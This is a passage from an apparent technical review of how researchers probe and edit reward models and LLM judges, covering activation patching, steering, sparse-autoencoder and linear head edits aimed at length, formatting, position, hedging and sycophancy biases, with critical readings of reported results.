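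The last column suggests an even more cautious conclusion. RM-Gemma-2B appears to beat GPM on helpfulness, correctness and coherence while barely exceeding chance on harmlessness. A different reward model, UltraRM-13B, has the same harmlessness score and almost the same five other numbers, shifted by one row. On the harder version of the benchmark, RM-Gemma-2B scores 45.5% on harmlessness, which is 100 minus 54.5. Classifiers reading the hidden states of two unrelated models would be unlikely to produce these figures, but classifiers that always gave the same answer would, because their accuracy would equal the share of test examples with that label. If that is what happened, 74.5% on correctness is the accuracy of a constant guess, and GPM's 72.6% is no evidence that its representation holds correctness in linear form. Only the harmlessness results clearly exceed the apparent guessing rate.

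Huo and colleagues report that MRMBench scores predict how well a reward model works in training. Across ten reward models, the scores had a correlation of 0.89 with the quality of the language models trained against those reward models, compared with 0.78 for RM-Bench. The reward models differed mainly in how much preference data they had seen, from 50,000 to 400,000 pairs, and more data could easily improve both the probes and the trained models. The hidden states also helped identify doubtful scores. The team computed the average hidden state for each level of each attribute and discarded training samples far from all of these averages. A model trained this way won 62.5% of comparisons with its starting point, against 57.3% for ordinary training and 54.3% when the team discarded the same number of samples at random.

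The studies seem to disagree about which layer of a reward model to read. Huo and colleagues found that in two reward models, classifiers on the top layer consistently beat those on earlier layers. But Mukherjee and Sitaram found that the reward could be read better from the middle of the network. The reward read from the best layer had a rank correlation of 0.355 with the human labels, compared with 0.055 for the score from the model's own head. This comparison is weak evidence about reward models on ordinary pairs, because the model's own head was failing almost completely and choosing the best of many layers somewhat inflates its correlation.

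The two results are compatible because they compare different things. Huo and colleagues fitted a new classifier at every layer, and the top layer did best, so the later layers had not lost the attributes being tested. Mukherjee and Sitaram compared a middle layer with the reward model's existing head. If the top layer still held the information but the score did not reflect it, that would suggest the head is at fault, although nobody has yet shown both for the same reward model on the same data.

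## Interventions that locate bias inside evaluators

A probe can show that a judge's hidden states encode which answer is better, but not why the judge chose the worse one. The final projection might fail to use a good signal, or the error might arise many layers earlier. To find out, researchers change an evaluator's activations while it runs and check whether the verdict changes.

### Patching, ablation and steering

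Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which for a judge looks like this:

1. Write two prompts that differ in one respect, such as the order of the two answers.
2. Run the judge on one prompt and store its activations.
3. Run the judge on the other prompt, but overwrite one activation, such as the hidden state at layer 20, with the stored one.
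4. Let the remaining layers run as usual, and compare the verdict with that of an unpatched run.

If copying the hidden state flips the verdict, that state carried enough information to decide it. The pair of prompts determines what the experiment tests, so finding where length affects the verdict requires prompts that differ in length. For a reward model, a preference pair already supplies the two texts, as Nadaf (2026) points out in *reward-lens*, which presents a software library for such experiments.

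In ablation, a researcher sets the output of an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) to zero, or projects a direction out of the hidden state, and checks whether the bias disappears. In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of a chosen direction v to the hidden state h, giving h + αv, and checks whether the score changes. Any large disturbance can change a verdict, so the result means little unless intervening on random heads, or using random directions of the same size, has a much weaker effect.

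*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) patched activations in both directions to study sycophancy in question-answering models. Copying a late-layer activation from a run without the user's opinion into a run with it cut sycophantic answers by 36% in a Llama model. The reverse swap raised them to 47%. A probe could have shown only that the user's opinion was readable at that layer, not whether it affected the answer.

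### Where the verdict forms

Mukherjee and Sitaram ran such interventions on 41 of their 50 judges. They swapped the two answers, copied the last token's hidden state from the swapped run at each of ten depths, and recorded the shallowest depth at which the verdict flipped for most item pairs. The median was 0.58 of the way through the network. When they applied the judge's own final projection to every layer, the result first matched the eventual verdict at a median depth of 0.91. In a 40-layer judge, these depths would be around layers 23 and 36. In 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements, the patch flipped the verdict at a shallower depth than the one where the projection first matched it.

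The middle layers therefore encode the verdict in a form that later layers can use but the final projection cannot yet decode. On adversarial pairs, the projection gave the wrong answer at every depth. This is evidence against the popular view that a judge computes the right answer halfway through and the last layers then overwrite it.

The 0.58 figure is approximate because it comes from ten depths and 8 to 12 item pairs per judge. The patch also covers only the last token, so it detects when the deciding information reaches that token. The judge may have compared the two answers earlier, at other tokens. When a judge graded a single answer against a rubric, the verdict formed much later, at a relative depth of 0.9 to 1.0.

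Nadaf applied each reward model's own head to its earlier layers, using about 695 preference pairs. In Skywork, the score gap between the two responses reached half its final size 90 to 93% of the way through the layers, close to the 91% found for the judges. In ArmoRM, it did so at 64 to 78%. This estimate is rougher because ArmoRM combines 19 objectives and Nadaf used the average of their directions.

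### Why the largest contribution may not be the cause

There is a cheaper way to look for the source of a score. The final hidden state is the sum of what every layer adds to it, so a reward model's score splits exactly into one term per component:

r = w·h₀ + Σ (w·a_ℓ + w·m_ℓ) + b

Here h₀ is the initial vector for the last token, and a_ℓ and m_ℓ are what the attention heads and the feed-forward network add at layer ℓ. The formula treats the final normalisation as part of w. The largest terms are not necessarily the causes of the score.

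These terms poorly predict the causal effects measured by patching. Nadaf ranked components by these terms and by the effect of patching them, and found average correlations between the two rankings of −0.26 in Skywork and −0.03 in ArmoRM. Mukherjee and Sitaram found a correlation of 0.31 across their judges, with the largest contributions around layer 30 and the largest causal effects around layer 18. They estimate that 82% of the biased effect is indirect. A component in the middle of the network changes the hidden state, later layers transform that change, and the resulting change in the verdict is attributed to the later layers.

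An engineer who used such a breakdown to decide which part of an evaluator to edit would therefore often edit the wrong part.

### Removing a bias without improving the judge

Mukherjee and Sitaram traced part of the judges' position bias to a few attention heads. Switching off the highest-ranked heads reduced the bias by 33–54%, whereas switching off random heads reduced it by about 3%. Switching off heads selected on one benchmark also reduced the bias by 51% on others. But roughly half of the bias remained, and averaging the verdicts over both orders of the answers cancels position bias without changing the model.

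To remove length bias, they fitted a probe to predict which answer was longer and projected the probe's direction out of the hidden state. Their measure of length bias fell from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight preference for shorter answers, but the judges agreed with people no more often than before.

If length bias were the judge's only problem, removing length should have raised agreement, at least where the longer answer is worse. Suppose a judge gives quality a weight of 0.1, length 0.8 and polish 0.3. A short right answer with quality 1 and nothing else scores 0.1, while a wrong answer with length 1.5 and polish 1 scores 1.5. Deleting length lowers the wrong answer's score to 0.3, but it still wins because the weight on quality is still only 0.1. If a new head also raised that weight to 1, the right answer would score 1 and rank first.

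Unchanged agreement could also mean that the edit corrected some verdicts and made about as many others wrong, since longer answers are sometimes better. Either way, an engineer who measures only the bias would call this repair a success. Probes on the same kind of hidden states did far better than the verdicts, even on pairs balanced for length, so the repair needed to read the quality signal from those states as well as remove length information.

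### Steering scores up and down

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied judges that grade one answer at a time, from 1 to 10. They added cues to answers to 4,500 questions without changing the answers' content. The seven kinds of cue concerned the answer's source, its length, other reviewers' opinions, citations, tone, claims of careful revision, and the author's social identity. Each kind had a favourable and an unfavourable version.

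Unfavourable cues lowered the average score from each of the seven judges, by 0.36 (GPT-4.1) to 0.94 points (Qwen3-14B). Favourable cues had a much smaller effect. With Llama 3.1 8B, a note that most reviewers had found the answer unhelpful lowered its score by 1.56 points, but a note that most had found it helpful also lowered the score, by about half a point.

The team examined the hidden states of three open judges. To find the direction for an unfavourable cue, they compared hidden states with and without the cue, using pairs in which it had lowered the score by at least two points. At layer 25 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, three to five directions captured most of the change for each kind of cue. Deeper layers separated biased from clean inputs more sharply on most measures, and two methods of estimating the direction agreed more closely there. However, an ordinary classifier did best in the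 intermediate layers, perhaps because it could still use the cue's wording there.

Adding an unfavourable cue's direction to clean inputs lowered their scores, as the cue itself would have. The table gives the shift in points for four such cues. It also gives the shifts from two controls, which added the directions of other cues or random directions at equal strength.

| Cue | Its own direction | Another cue's direction | Random direction |
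|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' opinions | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| Author's identity | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Citations | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Claimed revision | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

Subtracting the direction from biased inputs closed 52–62% of the gap to the clean scores in the three cases the team highlights.

Random directions are a weak control because, in a space of 4,096 dimensions, they hardly overlap with anything the judge uses. Another cue's direction, shown in the middle column, is a more informative control. It produced 39–45% of the full effect, so a good part of what these directions carry is not specific to the cue. Some of it probably reflects the low score itself. The team selected the pairs because their scores fell, so the estimated direction mixes the cue with the lower score, and pushing along a "lower score" direction would reduce any score.

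The steering results also give little evidence of where the bias enters. The strongest effect, for reviewers' opinions, came from an edit at layer 31, which is so close to the output that a direction there can control the score regardless of where the bias began.

Xu and colleagues claim that the direction is sufficient to move scores. They do not claim that it is the only route, or the natural one, by which the bias reaches the scores. Testing that would require path-by-path patching. They also do not present steering as a debiasing method or claim that it outperforms existing ones.

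The most practical result is a warning system, a linear classifier that uses the hidden state's projections onto the bias directions to predict whether a cue will lower an answer's score by at least one point. It reached an AUROC of 0.82 on three benchmarks not used to fit it, compared with 0.85 on familiar ones. A more flexible classifier reached 0.93 in development but fell to 0.75 on the new benchmarks. A language model that read only the text scored 0.63, but it had no training examples, so the linear classifier's advantage may come partly from training on labeled examples.

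### Formatting in the earliest layers

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, edited reward models much nearer the input. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that express a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a dictionary that holds 131,072 of them per layer. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning. One, for example, responds to the double asterisks that mark bold text.

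The team had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 responses in Markdown, then made a copy of each with the markup removed. They ranked autoencoder features by how strongly and consistently they responded to the markup, and kept the top ten. When a reward model scored a response, they set those ten features to zero, rebuilt the hidden state from the rest, and let the model continue. Most of the 100 highest-ranked features were in layers 1 to 3. However, the search covered only layers 0 to 9 and would have missed any formatting features in the upper two thirds of the network, because the autoencoders came from the underlying base model and reconstructed the reward models' later layers badly.

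The table shows RM-Bench accuracy averaged over six reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B. Style favours the correct response in Easy pairs and the incorrect one in Hard pairs.

| Method | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 88.1 | 74.2 | 46.2 | 69.5 |
| SteerRM | 83.0 | 73.1 | 53.5 | 69.9 |
| Subtracting the average difference | 41.7 | 52.1 | 60.8 | 51.5 |

SteerRM raised accuracy on Hard pairs by 7.3 points (3.4 to 10.3 for individual models) and lowered it on Easy pairs by 5.1. Accuracy fell by a point on Normal pairs, which are the best test of whether a model judges content well because their styles match. As with the length direction in judges, the edit weakened a bias without making the evaluator better at recognising the right answer. Most of the bias remained, since the gap between Easy and Hard pairs shrank only from about 42 points to 30.

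For the cruder edit in the bottom row, Sun and colleagues averaged the difference between hidden states with and without Markdown, then subtracted that average at each layer they edited. Accuracy collapsed, which they attribute to entanglement, meaning that the average difference contains information about quality as well as formatting. That may be part of the reason, but the edit also subtracts the same vector from plain responses, which had no formatting to remove. And it repeats the subtraction at every edited layer, although each layer's difference already includes what earlier layers passed on. The result shows that careless suppression is dangerous, but it doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that sparse autoencoders are necessary, because null-space projection would be a fairer comparison.

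Reward models also differ in how they use the same features. Removing Skywork's ten features from another reward model, Tulu, raised accuracy on Hard pairs by 28.4 points but lowered it by 37.7 points on Easy pairs and 6.5 points overall.

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) looked for individual neurons whose activity tracked length, paragraph breaks, overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks or bold text. Most of these were also in the early layers. Setting these neurons, under 2% of the total, to their median values raised accuracy on Hard pairs from 45.7% to 47.6% in one reward model and lowered it from 49.8% to 49.0% in another. These small effects suggest that many of the chosen neurons track style but have little influence on the score.

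One would expect an early layer to detect asterisks, whatever the model later does with that information. These experiments locate where the cue enters the model. The preference for the cue could form anywhere after that point, including in the head, and blocking the cue would hide the preference wherever it forms.

### Output formats in AI judges

Some errors arise close to the output. Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two sentences about a boy jumping into a lake at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. To find the source of such contradictions, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, traced which connections between components mattered when each of five judges gave a rating or a yes-or-no style answer on the same material. The two sets of connections shared a core in the middle and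 late layers, but each had its own late branches, mostly attention heads that turn the judgment into the requested kind of token.

Setting the shared core to zero destroyed the judges' ratings. In four of the five judges, it usually harmed factual knowledge less than removing the same number of random components did, so the core appears fairly specialised. The core was not specialised in Gemma-3-12B, where accuracy on clinical knowledge questions fell from 79% to 18% when it was set to zero, but only to 56% after random removals.

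The team then patched the core's activations from a prompt that had earned a 5 into a prompt whose answer would have been negative. In Qwen2.5-7B, the answer turned positive at least 99% of the time on three tasks (logical inference, sentence similarity and preferences between responses), so the judgment evidently carried over to the new format. Patching flipped far fewer answers in the other four judges, at most 4.2% on logical inference and between 5% and 41% on preferences.

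Feldhus and colleagues attribute these failures to the late branches, arguing that a branch with three possible labels divides the signal so much that no label gets enough to be selected. They acknowledge that the core's activity might itself depend on the format, in which case there was no common judgment to transfer. Their account is convincing for Qwen2.5-7B and plausible for the rest. It also concerns only consistency. A shared core biased toward long answers would pass that bias on to every format.

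### Whether only the readout is wrong

The idea that only the readout is wrong explains the contradictions between formats in Qwen2.5-7B, but little else. Judges encode a verdict well before the final projection can decode it, and later layers use that verdict. Length and position influence it through components inside the network. Replacing the final projection would change neither the early verdict nor these influences on it.

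A better head can still correct a readout error, wherever the error began. For example, a bias can enter at layer 3 and determine the verdict by layer 23 while a signal of quality also persists to the final layer, where a new head can use it. This seems to happen in Mukherjee and Sitaram's judges on adversarial pairs, though perhaps not on JudgeBench.

The bias also reaches the new head, so training it on labels that reward long answers would bring the bias back. Editing the early layers would guard against this, but it leaves the weight on quality unchanged, which is why SteerRM's overall accuracy barely changed. Editing the early layers and fitting a new head therefore complement each other. Mukherjee and Sitaram came close to combining the two when they fitted probes to hidden states stripped of surface features. The evidence is less complete for reward models, because the experiments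 that trace their biases to early layers did not also fit a new head.

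## Editing the head of a reward model

The head of a standard reward model is one vector of weights, so an engineer can change what the model rewards with simple arithmetic. Three methods published in 2026 estimate a direction in the hidden states that is associated with an unwanted feature, such as length, and change the head's weight along that direction. The edit leaves the backbone and its hidden states unchanged, so any wrong judgment the edit corrects was a readout error.

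### The same edit in two forms

Fein and colleagues edited the hidden state. If p is the unwanted direction, scaled to length 1, they replaced the final hidden state h with

h − α(p·h)p

where α is the strength of the edit and α = 1 gives ordinary null-space projection. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, left the hidden state alone and replaced the head w with w − α(w·p)p. For a linear head, the two edits give every response the same score, as in the earlier case of full removal:

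w·[h − α(p·h)p] = w·h − α(w·p)(p·h) = [w − α(w·p)p]·h

The methods therefore differ only in how they choose p and α. After the edit, the head's weight along p is (1 − α)(w·p). An α of 0.5 halves the weight, an α of 1 removes it, and an α above 1 reverses its sign. In the earlier example of a head with weights of 1 for quality and 0.8 for length, α = 0.875 lowers the length weight to the repaired value of 0.1, while α = 1.5 turns it into a penalty of 0.4. To remove several directions, one first makes them perpendicular to each other and then subtracts each in turn.

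The formula also implies that an edit does nothing if w·p is zero, because the head already ignores p, however clearly the hidden states encode length. If p is perpendicular to the quality direction, the edit cannot raise the head's weight on quality, even if that weight is too low.

The two forms are not equivalent if the head has a nonlinear layer. Suppose a head adds a bonus of max(0, l − 1) for length l. Halving l removes all of the bonus when l = 2 but only two thirds of it when l = 4, so α does not scale the bias by the same factor for every answer, and there is no single vector w to edit. The same is true of edits in earlier layers, such as those by Sun and colleagues and by Shinoda and colleagues, because the edited activations still pass through nonlinear layers.

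### Finding the direction

Fein and colleagues estimated each direction from pairs of examples that differ in the unwanted feature. They averaged the hidden states of each side and took the difference:

p ∝ mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

For length, h⁺ came from padded solutions to school math problems and h⁻ from concise solutions to the same problems. For uncertainty, one answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" and the other gave the same answer without hedging. For position, the correct option came first in one list and last in the other. Most of the question sets supplied 500 examples for this purpose.

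The theorem behind *LEACE* explains why a difference of averages is a sensible choice. Projecting it out at full strength makes the two averages equal, which is enough to prevent any linear classifier from detecting a two-valued feature. The edited head must then give padded and concise solutions the same average score on the examples used to find p. Since this guarantees a smaller bias on those examples, the edit should be judged by whether the bias stays small on new data and whether anything useful is removed.

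*LEACE* itself makes the averages equal while changing the hidden states as little as possible. Let δ be the difference between the averages and Σ the covariance matrix of the hidden states, which records how they normally vary. For a linear head, the *LEACE* edit is

w − (w·δ) Σ⁻¹δ / (δ·Σ⁻¹δ)

Both edits set the weight along δ to zero, but this one adjusts w along Σ⁻¹δ, which puts more emphasis on entries where the feature is large relative to ordinary variation. The two edits therefore affect other features differently, which matters because nobody refits the head afterwards. The 2026 methods all use the simpler edit.

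### Length, uncertainty and position

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models: three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one from the research institute AllenAI, and an older one built on DeBERTa, a much smaller language model. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model scored a correct mathematics solution above a wrong one, before and after the length edit.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Padded correct solution |
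|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 |

The AllenAI model had penalised padding so heavily that its accuracy fell by 25 points when the correct solution was long. The edit cut this gap to about 6 points without hurting accuracy on concise solutions, so most of these errors were readout errors. DeBERTa had the opposite bias, and scored 83.7% on padded solutions because it rewarded length. Once the edit removed this bias, it did no better than guessing on padded or concise solutions, so it still could not recognise correct mathematics.

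The uncertainty edit had the largest effect, cutting the average accuracy lost to hedging from 22.6 points to almost zero. It also revealed a signal of whether the model could answer the question, which a stronger, nearly constant preference for unhedged answers had masked. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the Skywork model built on Llama had preferred the unhedged version of a correct answer to the hedged one 99.7% of the time when it ranked the plain answers correctly and 98.6% of the time when it did not. After the edit, the figures were 65.4% and 33.7%. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the edited model preferred the unhedged version when it could rank the answers correctly and the hedged version when it could not. However, the edited Skywork model favours a needless hedge on about a third of the MMLU questions it can answer.

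Fein and colleagues count position among the biases that a linear edit can fix, but their results for it are weaker. They measured how much accuracy varied as the correct option moved from A to D. On mathematics questions, the standard deviation fell after the edit from 27.7 to 4.3 points for DeBERTa and from 10.8 to 7.9 for the AllenAI model. It stayed at about 7.6 for the Skywork model built on Llama.

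These edits did little harm to general accuracy and did not improve it. The average on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length edit, and fell by the same amount after an edit that combined length, position, uncertainty and stated confidence. The uncertainty edit alone left the average at 70.1%. Fein and colleagues call the edited models no worse than the originals because the loss was reliably smaller than five points. Five points is a generous margin, because it matches the spread between the top five models on the benchmark's leaderboard.

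RewardBench 2 also tested whether a length direction estimated on mathematics works on other text. It clearly did for DeBERTa, whose correlation between score and length fell from 0.611 to 0.067. For the four newer models, the correlation rose slightly, for example from 0.369 to 0.441 for the AllenAI model. Fein and colleagues see this rise as the expected result of removing an excessive penalty on long answers. But the correlation was already positive before the edit, and the AllenAI model's accuracy on the benchmark fell from 79.8% to 77.9%. The edit may have corrected a penalty that applied to padded mathematics but not to text in general.

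Some edits also greatly shrank the scores. In one Skywork model, removing the uncertainty direction cut the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses from 20.2 to 5.2 but barely changed accuracy. This affects any system that uses the size of the gap.

### How strong the edit should be

Fein and colleagues used α = 1 for all these edits, but varied it in a test of stated confidence. They appended "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each correct answer and recorded which version the reward model scored highest. A well-calibrated model would favour "high" on questions where it can identify the correct answer and "low" where it cannot. The table gives the correlation between the preferred confidence level and the model's correctness, after removing the directions for the three confidence levels.

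| Reward model | No edit | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |

Full removal doubled the correlation for the larger Qwen3 model, but a slightly stronger edit eliminated it. Under the formula for the edited weight, α = 1.5 reverses the head's preference for confident wording and halves its strength. The head then probably favours "low" for nearly every answer, which may explain the lost correlation, since always favouring "low" is as uninformative as always favouring "high".

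Even full removal of the directions for stated confidence made the two Llama models worse. Their preferences had been fairly well calibrated, so these directions evidently carried information about correctness. An engineer cannot determine the right removal strength from the geometry and needs labelled examples to choose it.

### Sycophancy resists the edit

To study sycophancy, Fein and colleagues added a suggested answer to the user's question. On questions they could answer correctly without a suggestion, the models endorsed a wrong suggestion 24–63% of the time and a right one 60–100% of the time. The team then removed a direction that separated agreeing with the user from disagreeing. The table shows the results in per cent, averaged over four question sets. The middle column covers questions the model could answer on its own, and the last column covers those it could not.

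| Reward model | Accepts a wrong suggestion | Accepts a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67.3 → 64.4 | 43.5 → 29.0 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 45.6 → 34.8 | 47.3 → 25.6 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 25.8 → 18.3 | 43.6 → 25.7 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 51.9 → 50.1 | 81.8 → 28.0 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 29.3 → 24.5 | 39.2 → 26.5 |

Every model lost more useful agreement than harmful agreement. The AllenAI model's useful agreement fell by 54 points and its harmful agreement by 2 points.

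Any edit that only makes the head give less weight to users will cause part of this loss. In the last column, the model would have chosen a wrong answer on its own, so the user's suggestion was the best evidence available. A good evaluator would rely on users when its own information is weak and overrule them when it is strong. Doing this requires a feature that combines agreement with correctness, as in the earlier example of a reply that is right only when the user is right.

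Some models already seem to have a feature that distinguishes right suggestions from wrong ones. On questions it could answer, the larger Qwen3 model endorsed 96% of right suggestions and 24% of wrong ones. A head that only rewarded agreement could not produce this difference. Removing the agreement direction does not give the feature more weight, though a better head might.

The edit may also have removed information about correctness. Fein and colleagues found that, on mathematics questions, the AllenAI model became more likely to accept a wrong suggestion (from 75.6% to 88.7%) and much less likely to accept a right one (from 96.3% to 27.6%). Reducing the influence of users' suggestions would lower both rates, but a loss of information about which answers are right would produce this pattern.

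### Sensitivity to a model's style

Fein and colleagues also classify sensitivity to writing style as a resistant bias. They measured how probable each of 4,800 responses was under ten language models. A response that is much more probable under one model than under the others is typical of that model's style. They then correlated this measure with the reward models' scores.

The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but some were much larger. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Four of the five gave lower scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-0.5B, with correlations from −0.04 to −0.20.

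It isn't clear how much of this is an error. Qwen2.5-7B is far more capable than Qwen2.5-0.5B, so text that resembles its output may be better. Fein and colleagues argue that no single linear edit can remove the bias, because style is entangled with content and depends on the prompt. Their correlations are consistent with this explanation but do not test it.

### Missing information or several directions

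Fein and colleagues call sycophancy and style "high-complexity" biases. This could mean that the hidden states lack what a linear head would need, which would make the mistakes representation errors. Or it could mean only that each bias lies along several directions, and removing more of those directions might work.

They looked for evidence with iterative null-space projection (INLP), an older erasure method. It trains a linear classifier to tell two groups apart, projects out the classifier's weight vector, and trains another classifier on what remains. The table gives the range of AUROC (0.5 is chance) over the five reward models.

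| Groups to separate | Before projection | After one projection |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short answers | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Hedged and flat answers | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Positions in a list | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Agreement with wrong and with right users | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |
| Writing styles | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |

The figures after projection are weak evidence of how many directions a feature needs. INLP removes the direction the classifier relied on, which usually differs from the difference between the group averages. Suppose a feature raises two entries of the hidden state by 1 each, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in the first entry and 0.2 in the second. The classifier separates the groups nearly perfectly by relying almost entirely on the less noisy second entry. Removing its weight vector leaves most of the difference in the first entry, so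 a new classifier still reaches an AUROC of about 0.75. Removing the difference between the averages would have hidden the feature in one step. Fein and colleagues attribute the smallest Skywork model's drop from 1.00 to 0.77 on length to several directions, but it could have this same cause. By the same test, style was on average closer to a single direction than length was.

The figures before projection are more informative. The length row shows whether a classifier can detect the spurious feature, while the sycophancy row shows whether it can tell good agreement from bad, which a repaired head would need to do. The sycophancy AUROC was between 0.57 and 0.61 for three of the five models and at chance for DeBERTa, so much of the remaining sycophancy in these four models is probably representation error with respect to linear heads. The AUROC was 0.77 for the larger Qwen3 model, which was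 also the least sycophantic, so a head fitted to well-chosen labels might do better there. For style, the experiments do not show which of the two explanations is correct.

A method that removes several directions at once gives some support to the other explanation, for a different set of errors. For *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) built 784 pairs of answers to questions about law, policy and compliance, and added the 419 pairs of LLMBar. In each legal pair, a language model had rewritten a good answer to include one defect, such as an invented authority or a missing caveat, while keeping its length. For each reward model, they chose the three or four kinds of defect it handled worst. For each kind, they took the training pairs the reward model got wrong and averaged the difference between the hidden states of the bad and good answers to get one direction. The edit reduces or reverses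 the head's weight along all of these directions.

HARVE learns from labels, although it needs no gradient steps. For one kind of defect, the edit moves w towards the good answers in the misjudged pairs and away from the bad ones. One step of ordinary head training would move it in roughly the same way. This may be why HARVE improves accuracy when edits that remove only a surface feature do not. Averaged over the paper's results for eight reward models, accuracy on held-out examples of the targeted defects rose from 62% to 86%, and accuracy on the other kinds went from 80% to 81%. Further fine-tuning the same models on a mixture of general pairs and the legal pairs gave 70% accuracy on the targeted defects. On RM-Bench Hard, the average rose from 56.4% to 61.7%, and one model accounted for half of the gain. The team had taken RM-Bench into account when setting the strength of the edit, so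 the benchmark wasn't a fully independent test.

The team also split each direction into a part shared with long, elaborate answers and a remainder specific to the defect. On average, removing the shared part lowered accuracy on the targeted defects by 0.8 points, removing the remainder raised it by 5.3, and removing the whole direction raised it by 16.7. Liu, Bo and colleagues conclude that the errors arise from directions that interact, but the same pattern could occur if the two parts simply added to the score. Suppose a bad answer gains 0.6 from style and 0.6 from its defect, and loses 0.3 for being wrong. It then outscores the good answer by 0.9. Removing either gain leaves it ahead by 0.3, and removing both puts it behind. A reward model can therefore need several edits even when no single feature is complex.

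### Choosing edits without preference labels

Fein and colleagues decided in advance which feature to remove. BiasReducer instead prepares an edit for each of seven attributes (length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy) and chooses among them for each new dataset. It works in four steps:

1. Train an encoder on 53,678 preference pairs. The encoder expresses the difference between the hidden states of the chosen and rejected responses as a short list of numbers, with one number reserved for each attribute. The number for length, for example, has to follow the difference in word count, and has to move the right way when someone lengthens or shortens a response. An extra number absorbs changes common to all rewrites, so that traces of the rewriting don't pass for an attribute.
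2. For each attribute, compute the covariance C between the hidden states of ordinary responses and the attribute's number. The edit changes the head's weight along C.
3. Try twelve strengths from 0.125 to 2, and keep the one that changes scores the most without lowering accuracy on separate preference pairs by more than two points.
4. On the new dataset, rank the attributes by how strongly they vary with the original scores, and again by how much their edits change those scores. Add the two ranks. The simple version applies the edit with the best total, and the full version combines up to four edits within the same two-point limit.

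The last step uses the new responses and their scores but no labels of which response is better. A modest sample is enough. On one benchmark, 100 pairs led to the same first choice as the full dataset in 89% of trials.

The covariance in step 2 is closely related to the difference of averages. For an attribute with two values, C points in the same direction as the difference between the two groups, and an edit of strength 1 makes the score uncorrelated with the attribute's number. However, Fein and colleagues compared answers with the same content, whereas BiasReducer estimates C from natural responses. If longer responses are also better on average, C includes some of that quality, and the two-point limit is the only safeguard against removing it.

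The covariance still mattered. When Liu, Miao and colleagues instead used the directions with which the network reconstructs each attribute, the average gains on three benchmarks fell from between 6 and 16 points to about half a point, so knowing where the hidden states represent an attribute was not enough to edit the head well.

The names of the attributes are approximate. On held-out pairs, the correlation between an attribute's number and its measured value averaged 0.55. For one reward model, BiasReducer ranked sycophancy first on RM-Bench Hard, which varies style rather than flattery, so the "sycophancy" direction evidently contains much general style.

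### What BiasReducer gains and what remains

Liu, Miao and colleagues tested five reward models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They compared the edits with two ways of further training the finished models. One, based on an earlier method called RRM, used extra pairs assembled from the original preference data. The other used responses rewritten to change the named attributes. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

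| Benchmark | Original | RRM training | Training on rewrites | One edit | Up to four edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Hard | 52.5 | 56.8 | 54.5 | 58.7 | 60.8 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8 | 37.6 | 37.0 | 48.5 | 50.8 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0 | 71.6 | 70.5 | 73.0 | 73.9 |

The combined edits beat both kinds of training on average, although RRM training was better for two of the five models on JudgeBiasBench. The comparison slightly favours the edits, because BiasReducer adapts to the responses in each benchmark while the trained models stay the same. It shows that editing can compete with a moderate amount of further training, but not how editing compares with training a reward model on better data from the start.

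All three benchmarks test for errors in one direction, which makes overcorrection hard to detect. The clearest case is Arena-StyleConflict, a set of 1,000 comparisons selected so that people preferred the shorter response and the other was at least 1.3 times as long, with at least as much formatting. A head that always chose the shorter response would score 100%. For one model, BiasReducer set the strength of its length edit on this benchmark to 1.5, which reverses the head's weight along that direction instead of removing it. Higher accuracy on such pairs could therefore come from a new bias toward brevity. The benchmarks also don't measure whether the sycophancy edit makes a model reject users who are right, the problem Fein and colleagues found. More generally, Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed test distribution cannot show whether a bias was removed, overcorrected or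 replaced by another.

The two-point limit on lost accuracy gives some protection, and one result suggests that it matters. For GRM, an 8-billion-parameter model, a single edit at strength 1 raised accuracy on RM-Bench Hard by 22.8 points. BiasReducer gained only 9.2 points with one edit, presumably because the limit forced it to choose a weaker one. If so, the stronger edit would have lowered accuracy on ordinary pairs.

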